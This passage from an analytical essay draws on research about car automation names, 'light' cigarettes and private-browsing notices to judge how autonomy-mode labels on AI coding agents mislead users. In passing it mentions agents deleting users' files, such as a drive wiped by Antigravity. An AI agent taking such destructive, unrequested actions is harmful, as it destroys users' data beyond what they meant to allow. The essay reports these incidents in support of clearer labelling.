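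Google's tutorial for the code editor, now a separate product called Antigravity IDE, describes the security mode as a choice of how much freedom the agent has. It tells readers to pick settings they are comfortable with. But people can be comfortable with a mode because they do not know what it allows. A sentence such as "A mistaken command can delete any file on this computer" would give them a specific risk to consider in their own situation.

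New users of the main app may not see a question about autonomy during setup. In Google's tutorial, setup goes from the visual theme to plugins to the terms of use, and the "Security Preset" comes later, in each project's settings. For the code editor, Google tells users in the same tutorial to accept the defaults at every step.

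## "Autopilot" and other names for driver assistance

Carmakers also sell automation that a person has to supervise, under names that range from modest ("Driving Assistant Plus") to grand ("Full Self-Driving"). Researchers have tested those names on the public, but similar evidence is still missing for agents' modes.

The names of driver assistance systems vary much more than the driver's duty does. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 2 system steers and controls the car's speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over without notice. Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist are all Level 2 systems. None of them allows the driver to read a book, so someone who would read with one of them on, but not with another, has misunderstood what the first one requires.

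### Beliefs from a name alone

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports the results. Interviewers asked each driver about two names, chosen at random from five names for driver assistance systems. They asked only whether certain activities would be safe while the system was on, without mentioning the carmaker or describing the system.

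In an IIHS survey reported in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). Respondents were also more likely to think that looking at the scenery, reading a book, talking on the phone and texting were safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap, compared with 3% for the other names. About 800 people answered for each name, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

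People's willingness to take their hands off the wheel was also poorly calibrated to what the systems required. They were more willing to do so with Autopilot than with any other system, even though Tesla's manual called its steering a "hands-on feature". Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed to be used without hands on the wheel, since it uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead.

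The survey measured what people believed, and few of them had driven a car with such a system. It also can't separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from the effect of Tesla's reputation. Interviewers didn't name the company, but many people would have known the system was Tesla's and may have remembered news stories about Teslas driving themselves.

The order changes among people who use the systems. In a later IIHS survey of regular users, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users, according to Gizmodo's *42% of Tesla Autopilot Users Say They Feel ‘Comfortable’ Treating Their Vehicles*. Months of hands-free driving may have persuaded Super Cruise users more than any name could, although the two cars also attract different buyers. A name probably matters most to people who know little else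 about a system, such as someone seeing an agent's setup screen for the first time.

### One car, two introductions

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, studied 90 drivers from the Washington area on a real road. None had used a Level 2 system before, and all drove the same car, a Cadillac equipped with Super Cruise, with its logos covered. Half were told the system was called "DriveAssist" and half were told "AutonoDrive". Within each half, a third read a printed guide, a third watched a video and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system.

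The two versions contained the same safety information and no false statements, but they differed in much more than the name.

| | "DriveAssist" | "AutonoDrive" |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | The system's limits and the driver's responsibility | The system's abilities and the driver's reduced workload |
| Photo in the guide | Hands on the lap, near the wheel | Hands behind the head, smiling |
| Video | A neutral narrator; the driver adjusts the heating | An energetic narrator who reads the limits quickly and flatly; the driver opens a bottle with both hands and drinks |
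| Demonstration | A neutral researcher who stays close to the controls | An exuberant researcher who vouches for the system |

Participants then answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles of motorway in roughly 35 minutes with the system on, and answered many of the same questions again.

Before the drive, the researchers described 18 situations and asked whether the system would control the car without the driver's help. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that it would in seven, including slowing down for a toll booth, which the system could not do. If the materials had made no difference, about one of the 18 situations would have shown a significant difference by chance. The researchers also described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking towards the road, and in all eight the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a crash. The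 group was also more willing to eat, use a phone or drive faster than usual.

The groups also differed on the road. In four two-minute samples, cameras recorded how often drivers had both hands well away from the wheel or both feet away from the pedals.

| Measure | "DriveAssist" | "AutonoDrive" |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first sample | 61% of the time | 81% |
| Hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
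| Feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| After the drive, didn't know that the system ignores vehicles to the sides | 16% of drivers | 56% |
| After the drive, said the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

Participants were allowed to take both hands off the wheel, so the first three rows show confidence, not rule-breaking. The fourth row shows a clear mistake about something every participant had been taught. Drivers who think the car monitors the lanes beside it may not react when another car drifts into their lane.

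The groups differed little on other measures. Of the 90 drivers, 88 correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The groups differed on only one of 17 questions about how to operate the system and read its displays. All the groups used the system for 92% to 93% of the route, and the introductions did not significantly affect their speed.

The test closest to an emergency also found no clear effect. Near the end of the outward leg, the system reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control without warning. The researchers had decided beforehand to count responses over four seconds as too slow, and by that measure the two groups did not differ reliably (p = 0.22). However, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet (2020) on the experiment says that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or longer (23% versus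 6%, or roughly nine people versus two). That difference may be real, but the numbers are small, and a researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel.

If Singer and Jenness had asked only whether drivers must pay attention, they would have concluded that both introductions worked perfectly. People can know that they have to supervise a machine and still be wrong about what it will do if they don't. A test of an agent's labels therefore needs to ask users specific questions about what a mode allows, not just whether they are responsible for what the agent does.

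Singer and Jenness also suggest that a name can influence even people who find it exaggerated, because many AutonoDrive drivers thought the name oversold the system and the group still overestimated it. Their figures don't establish this. The 42% who found the name exaggerated and the 56% who were wrong about the sides add up to less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap.

The format of the training had little effect on beliefs but some effect on driving. People who had ridden along with a researcher kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% after the printed guide and 49% after the video. They were also the least likely to take over within four seconds. Watching the system succeed may have reassured them more than any description, and a live demonstration of an agent finishing a job unaided could reassure users in the same way.

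### Was it the name or the text?

Singer and Jenness acknowledge that their results can't show how much the name contributed, because they changed the name, the text, the pictures and the presenter's manner together. The problem is clearest in the two combinations they did not test. The percentages are the share of drivers who answered the question about vehicles to the sides incorrectly after the drive.

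| | Materials that stress limits | Materials that stress abilities |
|---|---|---|
| "DriveAssist" | 16% | Not tested |
| "AutonoDrive" | Not tested | 56% |

Suppose a third group had heard the name "AutonoDrive" with the cautious materials. If 20% of that group had been wrong, the materials would account for most of the 40-point gap, and a company could keep the grand name as long as its materials were cautious. If 50% had been wrong, the name would account for most of the gap, and cautious materials would hardly help. The name might also matter only when the materials are vague, in which case the gap between names would be large with vague materials and small with cautious ones.

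Teoh's survey shows that changing the name alone can change beliefs, and the road experiment shows that a whole package can change both beliefs and driving. Neither shows that a name alone changes how people drive. A regulator deciding whether to ban a word needs to know whether it does, and so does an agent company considering a new label for a mode whose setup text will stay the same. A carmaker that wants attentive drivers doesn't need to know, because it can change everything at once.

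Most changes to agents' modes so far have the same problem, as do Apple's new steps for Full Disk Access. To separate the effect of a name from the effect of its text, a company would have to randomly assign new users to all four combinations of two names and two texts.

### What experience corrects

A misleading name is likely to do less lasting harm if people see the machine fail, because they then learn what it can and can't do.

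Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *Effects of preliminary information about adaptive cruise control on trust*, gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. One description listed all the possible failures, one left them out, and one added problems that did not exist. Participants then made three trips in a driving simulator over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system differed greatly after reading, then became more accurate in all three groups. But trust fell with each trip in the group that had not been told about the failures, and that group ended with the lowest trust. Trust generally rose in the group with the accurate description. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, attributes the decline to drivers encountering limitations they had not expected.

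This gives companies a commercial reason to be honest, since overselling increased trust only briefly. However, the simulator trips let people test their beliefs, while drivers on the real motorway rarely had that chance and became more confident. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high. Afterwards, 62% did, although the careful introduction had been designed to prevent such errors.

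The two groups' answers about collisions also became more alike. They differed on all eight situations before the drive but on only three after it. The gap narrowed because the better-informed DriveAssist group became more confident in five of the eight, moving towards the overconfident AutonoDrive group, whose answers did not change significantly. Experience therefore did not appear to correct the effects of marketing, but this was a single trip in dry daylight on a quiet road, and a longer or harder one might have taught the drivers more.

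Singer and Jenness summarise another experiment, in which Beggiato and three colleagues (2015) trained 15 people on adaptive cruise control and had them drive the same route ten times over two months. Their trust in the system stabilised after about five drives. Participants tended to forget the limitations they had learned about in training unless they encountered them on the road.

This is a problem for setup text that users read only once. If an agent works well for months, nothing reminds the user what the mode's description said about deletion, and by then the user may believe that the agent always asks before deleting anything.

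An introduction can also affect how well people respond when something goes wrong. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) used a simulated Level 3 system, which allows drivers to look away until it prompts them to take over. Some drivers read an introduction that promoted trust in the system, and others read one that lowered it. Those who read the trust-promoting version spent more time looking at another task and were less likely to intervene when the car behaved questionably. In a dangerous handover, they responded more slowly and crashed more often. The study varied introductory materials, not the system's name. It also had no neutral introduction, so it is hard to say whether the trust-promoting version made drivers respond worse or the other version made them respond better.

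### The California ruling

In 2017, long before the state of California ruled on Tesla's name for its system, Christopher Hart, a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, wrote that drivers might conclude from the name "Autopilot" that they need not pay any attention. The board had investigated a fatal crash and considered overreliance on the system a factor. As in the case in which Antigravity wiped a user's drive, the crash does not show what the driver thought the name meant.

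California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The DMV also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found the terms misleading. According to the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe, wrongly, that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a driver's constant attention.

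The California DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the proposed penalties (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days each. The department permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. On 17 February, the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

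Tesla went further than California required and stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) points out that this also steered owners towards Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla was moving to a subscription of $99 a month. Because the product and price changed along with the name, it would be hard to attribute any fall in misuse after February 2026 to the name change.

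Tesla also sued to overturn the finding. In a complaint dated 13 February, it argued that the DMV had never proved that consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Teoh's survey counts against Tesla, since nearly half of drivers thought hands-off driving was safe with "Autopilot". But those drivers had heard only the name, while buyers can also read the manual and see the car's warnings.

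The case against "Full Self-Driving" is stronger than the case against "Autopilot". *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus among regulators and developers, including Tesla, that "self-driving" refers only to a system whose user does not need to pay attention. "Autopilot" is more ambiguous. Aircraft pilots supervise their autopilots, so someone who knows aviation could call the name accurate, but many drivers take it to mean that the car does everything. Many labels on agents' modes, including "Auto", are similarly ambiguous.

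### Did "(Supervised)" help?

A British survey tested almost exactly the name change that Tesla made. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the answers of 2,186 people aged 16 to 75, whom Ipsos surveyed for the Department for Transport in March 2025. Both versions of the name refer to a system that requires the driver's full attention.

| What people believed | "Full Self-Driving" | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" |
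|---|---|---|
| No attention needed | 12% | 4% |
| Some attention needed | 32% | 39% |
| Full attention needed (correct) | 33% | 36% |
| Don't know how much is needed | 23% | 21% |
| The driver may take their hands off the wheel | 32% | 22% |
| The driver may watch TV on a built-in screen | 18% | 13% |
| The driver may use a hand-held phone | 18% | 12% |
| The driver may sleep or drink alcohol | 8% | 5% |
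| The driver has no legal responsibility | 7% | 2% |

The total share of wrong answers about attention was 44% for both names, and on that basis Moss and colleagues conclude that the word does not necessarily make things clearer. But the share who chose the most dangerous answer, that a driver never needs to be ready, fell by two-thirds with the word. Most of that change was a shift to the milder error that a driver needs to be ready only in some situations. Fewer people also thought that drivers could let go of the wheel or pick up a phone. The shift to a milder error is worth having for safety, even if the total share of wrong answers stays the same.

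The effect may be smaller in real life, because respondents were asked about both names and could notice the added word and adjust their answers, whereas a buyer usually sees only one version. The survey also measured only beliefs. "Supervised" is a vague instruction because it does not say what the driver has to do or how often. "Watch the road at all times" would be longer but harder to interpret as requiring only "some attention".

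In the same survey, 47% of respondents said they did not know how much attention Ford's "BlueCruise", a name that conveys very little, needs from the driver, while 26% were wrong and 27% were right. For "Autopilot", 23% did not know, 42% were wrong and 35% were right. Among people who gave an answer, about half were right for "BlueCruise" and 45% for "Autopilot", so people did not learn much from the obscure name. But more of them realized they did not know, and they may be readier to look it up. An agent company that can't find an accurate short name might do better with a meaningless one than with a word such as "Turbo", which people think they understand.

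People who had driven with driver-assistance features gave more wrong answers than those who had not about how much attention "Autopilot" needs (50% against 34%) and "Full Self-Driving" needs (52% against 38%). Moss and colleagues describe a "confident but mistaken" group that includes many men, younger people and graduates. Part of the gap may exist because people with experience were more willing to answer, since "don't know" can't be wrong. Even so, having used one automated system did not make people less likely to misread the names of others.

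The department commissioned the survey because a 2024 law allows the government to reserve terms for vehicles authorised to drive themselves. Moss and colleagues recommend considering both versions of "Full Self-Driving" for the list of reserved terms, along with "Autopilot" and several milder names. Such a list prevents the worst names but doesn't ensure that manufacturers choose good ones, as "BlueCruise" shows.

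### Explain the limits or the job?

If a name can't convey enough about a system, the text that accompanies it has to. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared two kinds of driver training in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems). One listed situations that the system can't handle, and the other explained the driver's responsibility. They found no difference between the two in what people knew or how much they intended to rely on the system. Both kinds lowered trust in situations where the system might fail.

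The two kinds of training had different effects once people drove. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and colleagues, 2024) compared them with no training in a simulator experiment. When there was no visible sign of trouble ahead, drivers who had learned about their responsibility took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at another task than either of the other groups. Drivers who had learned the list of limits took over more slowly than drivers with no training. One possible reason is that drivers given a list wait for something on it to happen, while those who know their responsibility keep watching the road.

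Knowing more about a driver assistance system does not necessarily lead to better decisions about when to use it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* reports two experiments in which every type of training generally improved people's knowledge of the systems. But a summary of the work, *Training Drivers for ADAS* (2025), reports no evidence that any type made people significantly better at switching a system off where it would not work reliably.

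Dashboard indicators have a similar problem. In an IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes and said whether its systems were active. A small wheel icon turned from green to grey when the car stopped steering, but most people without training struggled to tell that it had stopped. A brief explanation of the icons helped many people notice, but they often couldn't explain why the steering had stopped. Claude Code's status-bar symbols require at least as much interpretation from users.

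### What carries over to agents

The direction of these effects probably carries over to agents, but their size does not. Wording that stressed what a system can do raised people's estimates of its abilities even when the same text stated its limits, and agents' setup screens are written in much the same style. Three differences between driving and using an agent affect how strong the effects are likely to be.

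Drivers know that overestimating the car could kill them, which should make them more careful than agent users such as the one who approved dedupe.py, who was risking only files. If wording can influence drivers despite that danger, it could influence agent users more. But people who see little at stake may not read the wording at all, in which case the default will matter more than the name.

Agents give users worse feedback than cars give drivers. A driver sees the car drift towards the lane marking and can grab the wheel. An agent can delete a folder in a fraction of a second, and its user may not open that folder until months later. Experience is therefore less likely to correct a wrong belief about an agent, and quick reactions are of little use. This also makes the training studies less applicable to agents. Telling people to keep watching suits a driver, and perhaps someone who answers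 approval prompts, but a user who lets an agent run overnight needs to know beforehand what it can reach and whether a backup exists. A short statement of limits may help that user more than a reminder of responsibility, although nobody in these studies faced such a choice.

Many agent users are also experts, unlike most drivers. A programmer can work out what `rmdir /s /q d:\` will do, while few drivers could explain how a lane camera works. That expertise should help with individual commands, but it helps less with names, judging by the experienced drivers in the British survey and the specialist writer who misread `--full-auto`. Companies now sell agents to people who have never opened a terminal. Much like Teoh's drivers, these people know the name of a feature but have no experience of using it.

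Every Level 2 system requires the same attention, so its name only has to avoid suggesting otherwise. Users also have to be able to learn from an agent's labels how its modes differ. The driving studies provide good evidence that a name can create a false belief, but hardly any that a name of one or two words can create an accurate one. Drivers also see one name at a time, while agent users compare several in a menu, where one label can change how users interpret the others, an effect that a study of a single name would not detect.

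## Reassuring names: "light" cigarettes and private browsing

Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing too recently for anyone to know whether drivers' beliefs will change. Two older products with reassuring names have a longer record. Many governments banned the word "light" from cigarette packs, while browser makers kept the word "private" and relied on a notice to explain the limits of private browsing.

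### What "light" described

In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies then began to market "light" and "mild" cigarettes as safer. These words referred to a real design feature, small holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. *Tobacco industry response to a ban on lights descriptors* (Alpert, Carpenter and Connolly, 2017) uses manufacturers' reports to trace this ventilation from 1998 to 2013. Ventilation ranged from 10–18% in full-flavour cigarettes to 27–32% in lights and 50–60% in ultralights.

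A smoking machine, which takes standard puffs, measured less tar and nicotine from the ventilated cigarettes. Unlike the machine, many smokers cover the ventilation holes, knowingly or not, and they inhale more deeply, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes. The US National Cancer Institute confirmed in 2001 that light cigarettes were no less harmful than regular ones, and that many smokers had switched to them instead of quitting.

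"Light" therefore correctly described what the smoking machine measured but misled smokers about what they inhaled. A sandbox can fail in a similar way; for example, some of OpenAI's own staff allowed every Python command to run outside it.

### How many smokers believed it

*Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* reports a national survey of 678 American smokers in 2009, before the ban took effect. 20% agreed that light cigarettes were less harmful than regular ones, and 70% disagreed. *The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother* reports that 25% of 1,753 smokers in South Korea wrongly believed in 2010 that light cigarettes were less harmful.

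The word looks more influential when researchers ask people to choose. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, a systematic review of product labels, describes three surveys that asked smokers which pack they would buy to reduce the risk to their health. A large majority picked one labelled "light", "mild" or "ultra light". Some may have thought the difference was tiny but picked the pack that sounded least bad. Others may have known the official answer to a direct question but still acted on the impression the word gave them. A company testing an agent's labels should therefore ask users which mode they would pick for a folder with no backup, as well as whether they think a mode is safe.

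The name was probably not the only reason smokers thought light cigarettes were less harmful. In the Korean survey, smokers who found lights smoother on the throat and chest had about 45 times the odds of thinking them less harmful. The survey measured both beliefs at once, so it can't show which came first, but air in the smoke does make it feel milder. Likewise, an agent may feel safe because it works for hours without interrupting the user with a prompt, whatever the mode is called.

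### The word went and the colours stayed

A 2009 US law banned "light", "mild", "low" and similar words from cigarette packs and advertising from 22 June 2010. According to The Harvard Crimson, Philip Morris used a label on Marlboro Lights packs before the ban to tell smokers that the pack was changing but the cigarette was not, and that they should ask for "Marlboro in the Gold Pack" in future. Manufacturers across the industry replaced the banned words with colours, such as gold for light and silver for ultralight, and kept the same filters.

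In an earlier study by Connolly and Alpert, 92% of smokers said after the ban that they could easily identify their usual brand, and 68% correctly named the colour of its pack.

In sales data, Alpert and colleagues found no change in the market share of low-tar cigarettes after the ban. In a national survey of about 70,000 people a year, the share of smokers who used lights fell from 61.6% before the ban to 56.4% after it, but it had already been falling, and they found no additional drop after accounting for that trend. They also found no change in the share of new smokers who started on lights, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall or a large rise.

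The yearly survey figures are a little less clear than that summary. The share who reported smoking full-flavour cigarettes rose from 39.7% in 2010 to 43.8% in 2011, by far the largest change in the decade. Confusion about categories seems a likelier explanation than real switching, though some smokers may have switched. The survey relied on self-reports, packs no longer showed the category after June 2010, and there was no similar shift in sales.

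Alpert and colleagues conclude that the colours most likely sustained the false beliefs, but they did not measure beliefs themselves. Studies that did are more encouraging. Thailand removed "light" from packs in 2007, and *Socioeconomic Differences in the Effectiveness of the Removal of the “Light” Descriptor* reports that fewer smokers afterwards thought such cigarettes less harmful. The decline was steepest among people with lower incomes and less education. The systematic review found two studies that surveyed smokers before and after national bans. False beliefs were less common after the ban in both studies, but in one they later returned to their earlier level.

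Even a lasting decline would be hard to interpret, because a survey question about whether "light" cigarettes are less harmful measures beliefs about a word that smokers no longer see on the pack. A smoker might say that "light" cigarettes are no less harmful and still think that cigarettes in a gold pack are less harmful than those in a red one. Alpert and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged packs with lighter colours or colour names to be less harmful, much as they had judged packs labelled "light".

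When an agent's mode is renamed, the old meaning can therefore survive in whatever stays the same, such as a colour, an icon or a position in a list. If Google renamed "Turbo" but left it at the end of a list that starts with "Request Review", people might still read it as the most powerful setting. A release note that gives the old and new names side by side works like the notice on the Marlboro packs. It helps users who understood the old mode correctly to find it again, but users who misunderstood it will apply the same misunderstanding to the new name.

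### What private browsing hides

Every major browser has a private mode, which Chrome calls Incognito and Microsoft's Edge calls InPrivate. It mainly hides a person's browsing from other people who use the same device. According to Google's *Browse in Incognito mode*, Chrome discards the history and cookies (small files that let websites recognise a returning visitor) when the session ends, but keeps downloaded files and bookmarks. Websites, employers, schools and internet providers may still be able to see what the user does. Websites that use Google's services also send Google information about visits.

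Users can't tell from the word "private" whom their browsing is private from, just as they can't tell from "Auto" who checks an agent or what it can access. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018) found that the explanations in three browsers all failed to convey the mode's main purpose. Most interviewees misunderstood what the mode protected them from.

### Thirteen notices for an invented browser

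Browsers show a full-page notice whenever someone opens a private window. In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested whether these notices correct people's mistakes about private browsing. They recruited 460 Americans online and asked them to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each participant saw one of 13 notices, which all had the same design and used the name Onyx. Twelve came from Brave, Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Opera and Safari, including most of their mobile versions and an older version of Chrome's. The thirteenth was a control that vaguely promised to protect users' privacy and keep them safe.

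Participants then answered questions about 20 situations involving a man called Brian, who had just installed Onyx on a new computer. One question was whether his employer could track his browsing on the company's network. For most situations, the researchers asked about the ordinary and private modes separately, which showed whether a mistake was specific to private browsing.

| False belief | Ordinary mode | Private mode |
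|---|---|---|
| Google can't link searches made while signed in | 1.5% | 56.3% |
| Websites can't estimate the user's location | 5.2% | 40.2% |
| An employer can't track browsing on its own network | 1.1% | 37.0% |
| Websites can't see the device's network address | 0.7% | 25.2% |
| The government can't track browsing | 4.1% | 22.6% |
| The internet provider can't track browsing | 3.0% | 22.0% |

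Almost everyone understood these risks in the ordinary mode, so the mistakes came from what people thought private mode added. For example, 27.1% thought it gave better protection against viruses, which it does not. People did much better on effects they could see for themselves. Nearly all (97.2%) knew that downloaded files would stay on the computer.

Experience did not seem to help with the hidden effects. People who used private mode more often scored no higher. One participant had tested whether Google kept a record of a private search by starting to type it again later. When the browser did not complete the phrase, she concluded that Google had kept no record, but the test could only show what her own browser had stored. A user whose agent reports that a folder is tidy can make the same kind of mistake, because the folder looks tidy whether or not the agent deleted something important.

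### Which wording helped

Wu and colleagues scored each participant on the 14 situations that had the same correct answer for all browsers. The control group averaged 10.4. Only the groups that saw one of Chrome's two desktop notices scored significantly higher, averaging 11.1 for the current version and 11.3 for the older one. After adjustment for age, gender and other differences, each of these groups gave about one more correct answer than the control group.

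The researchers suggest that Chrome's notices worked because they denied likely misconceptions, for example by warning that an employer might still see the user's activity. That is plausible but not well established. The desktop notices from Brave and Firefox also warned about employers, and their scores were close enough to Chrome's that chance could explain the difference. Safari's mobile notice did nearly as well with no warnings, only a list of what the browser would not keep, such as pages visited, searches and information for filling in forms. Also, with 12 notices compared against one control, at least one would fairly often look better than the control by chance alone.

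The evidence for direct denials is stronger for individual beliefs. In both Brave and Firefox, the desktop notice listed who could still watch the user's browsing, but the mobile notice didn't.

| Notice | What it conveyed about being watched | Thought an employer couldn't track them | Thought an internet provider couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, desktop | The provider, employer and websites can still see the user | 13.5% | 5.4% |
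| Brave, mobile | Nothing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Firefox, desktop | An employer or provider can still know which pages the user visits | 17.1% | 5.9% |
| Firefox, mobile | The browser blocks parts of pages that may track the user | 45.7% | 37.1% |

In the control group, 40.5% made the mistake about employers. Each notice had only about 35 readers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gaps are large and appear in both browsers. One plain sentence seems to have prevented most of the mistakes it addressed. Overall scores barely changed because each notice addressed only a few of the 14 situations.

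True statements could also create new errors. According to Firefox's desktop notice, the browser would save downloads. It did save the files, but 77.1% of the notice's readers thought that the files' names would also stay in the browser's list of downloads, compared with 32.4% of the control group. That mistake makes people more careful than they need to be. Firefox's mobile notice encouraged a more serious one. The "tracking protection" in its heading meant blocking certain advertising trackers, but many readers thought it also prevented tracking by their employer and internet provider.

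Opera's mobile notice, headed "Your secrets are safe", was among the least successful, averaging 9.9. It did no better than the control, a deliberately empty promise that the mode would keep people safe, though the difference between the two was not significant. The control may have misled people too. The study had no group without a notice, so it can't show whether a weak notice is better than none.

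The study also can't show how much of the confusion came from the name, because the researchers called the feature "private browsing mode" for everyone. Some participants did reason from the word "private". One thought the mode must protect better against viruses because it "sounds and usually is more secure". Another argued that letting a website see a visitor's network address would defeat the purpose of privacy. Wu and colleagues suggest that browser makers consider changing the name. They told participants to read the notices and let them reopen the text while answering, so notices probably work less well in ordinary use.

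### The lawsuit over Incognito

Some of Google's own staff also wanted a new name. Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Incognito’ Mode Inspires Staff Jokes — and a Big Lawsuit* (2022) quotes a Chrome engineer who wrote in 2018 that "we need to stop calling it Incognito and stop using a Spy Guy icon", a figure with a hat and dark glasses. The engineer had just shared research on users' misunderstandings. This was apparently the study by Wu and colleagues, since TechRadar's *Incognito Mode's name is wrong, and even Google employees know it* cites its 460 participants and 56.3% figure. The engineer was astute to include the icon, because if Google had dropped only the word, the hat and glasses could still have conveyed its meaning, as the gold pack did for "light".

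Chrome users sued Google in June 2020, alleging that it collected data about their browsing in Incognito mode. According to a court filing in the case that Bloomberg describes, a product lead proposed changing the Incognito notice from "You are protected from other people who use this device" to "You are NOT protected from Google", but executives rejected the change. In 2021 Google's head of marketing told its chief executive that the company had to describe Incognito in "really fuzzy, hedging language" because the mode was not truly private. Google denied wrongdoing and said it had always been clear about how Incognito worked.

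The two sides agreed to settle in December 2023 and disclosed the terms on 1 April 2024. *Google is quietly deleting billions of records from Chrome users* (Liedtke, 2024) reports that Google agreed to delete billions of records and make its explanation of Incognito more prominent. Users received no money but kept the right to sue individually, and more than a thousand soon did so, according to Winston & Strawn's *Google Agrees to Scrub Users' "Incognito" Browsing Data* (2024).

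*Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2024) gives the new wording of the notice, which says that Incognito "won't change how data is collected by websites you visit" and the services those sites use, "including Google". This is more honest than the old notice, which listed websites, employers and internet providers but left Google out. But someone who doesn't know how websites normally collect data learns little from being told that nothing changes. The rejected sentence about Google was blunter and easier to understand, but it was too broad, because Incognito does keep searches out of a user's Google account if they stay signed out.

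Nobody appears to have published a test of the new notice, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the old or new notice, then compare how the two groups respond to statements from *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (2022), a survey in 12 countries. One such statement is that private mode stops their internet provider from seeing which websites they visit. Researchers could also add a question about Google.

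The settlement also required Google to keep blocking third-party cookies by default in Incognito for five years, which makes it harder for companies to follow a user from one website to another. Google therefore corrected the mismatch between the name and the product partly by improving the product, whereas the cigarette companies changed "light" to "gold" without improving theirs.

### What this means for "auto", "safe" and "sandboxed"

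The two cases don't show whether removing a misleading name works better than explaining it. The cigarette companies had a strong incentive to preserve the old meaning, and their customers were addicted. No browser maker tried a new name. But the three words that agent companies might use have different weaknesses, and the evidence applies differently to each.

"Auto" is vague, so users may trust the mode too much or too little. The browser study suggests that a company can keep the word if the text beside it corrects the specific misunderstanding, with wording such as "A second model checks most commands. It does not limit which files they can reach." A company that prefers a new name should also review the symbol beside it. In Claude Code, a better name for auto mode would still appear next to the double arrow that it shares with bypass mode.

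Like "private", "safe" doesn't specify what the user is protected from. An agent could delete files, leak them, send a message to the wrong person or spend money. A company would have to deny each false belief separately in a notice, and readers could still infer protections that it hadn't thought to deny. Companies would do better to avoid "safe", as well as "secure", which Google used for one of Antigravity's modes. A company that has already used either word can remove it, along with any shield or green tick, or add protection until the name is closer to the truth, as Google did with third-party cookies.

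"Sandboxed" is more like "light", because it refers to a real feature that engineers can measure. This makes it a better name than "safe", but users may still infer more protection than the feature gives. For example, they may think it protects the survey answers from the faulty dedupe.py. A short explanation can correct this: "Commands can change files only in this folder, but they can delete everything in it." The label should also reflect changes users make to the sandbox. A pack was still labeled "light" when a smoker covered the holes, but software can detect when a user has allowed commands to run outside the boundary. It could then change the label to "Sandboxed, with 3 exceptions" and list the exceptions when the user clicks on it.

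## Browser security warnings: wording, design and repetition

A browser's full-page security warning makes the user choose before continuing, much as an agent's approval prompt does, whereas people can ignore the notice in a private-browsing window. Browser makers have recorded how people responded to millions of these full-page warnings in ordinary use. There is little comparable evidence from research on car names and cigarette packs of how wording and design change behaviour.

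### What a certificate warning asks of the user

When a web address starts with "https", the browser encrypts the connection and checks the site's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. If the check fails, an attacker on the network may be posing as the site to read or change what the user sends and receives, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire or set it up wrongly. The browser usually can't tell which, so it stops and lets the user leave or continue.

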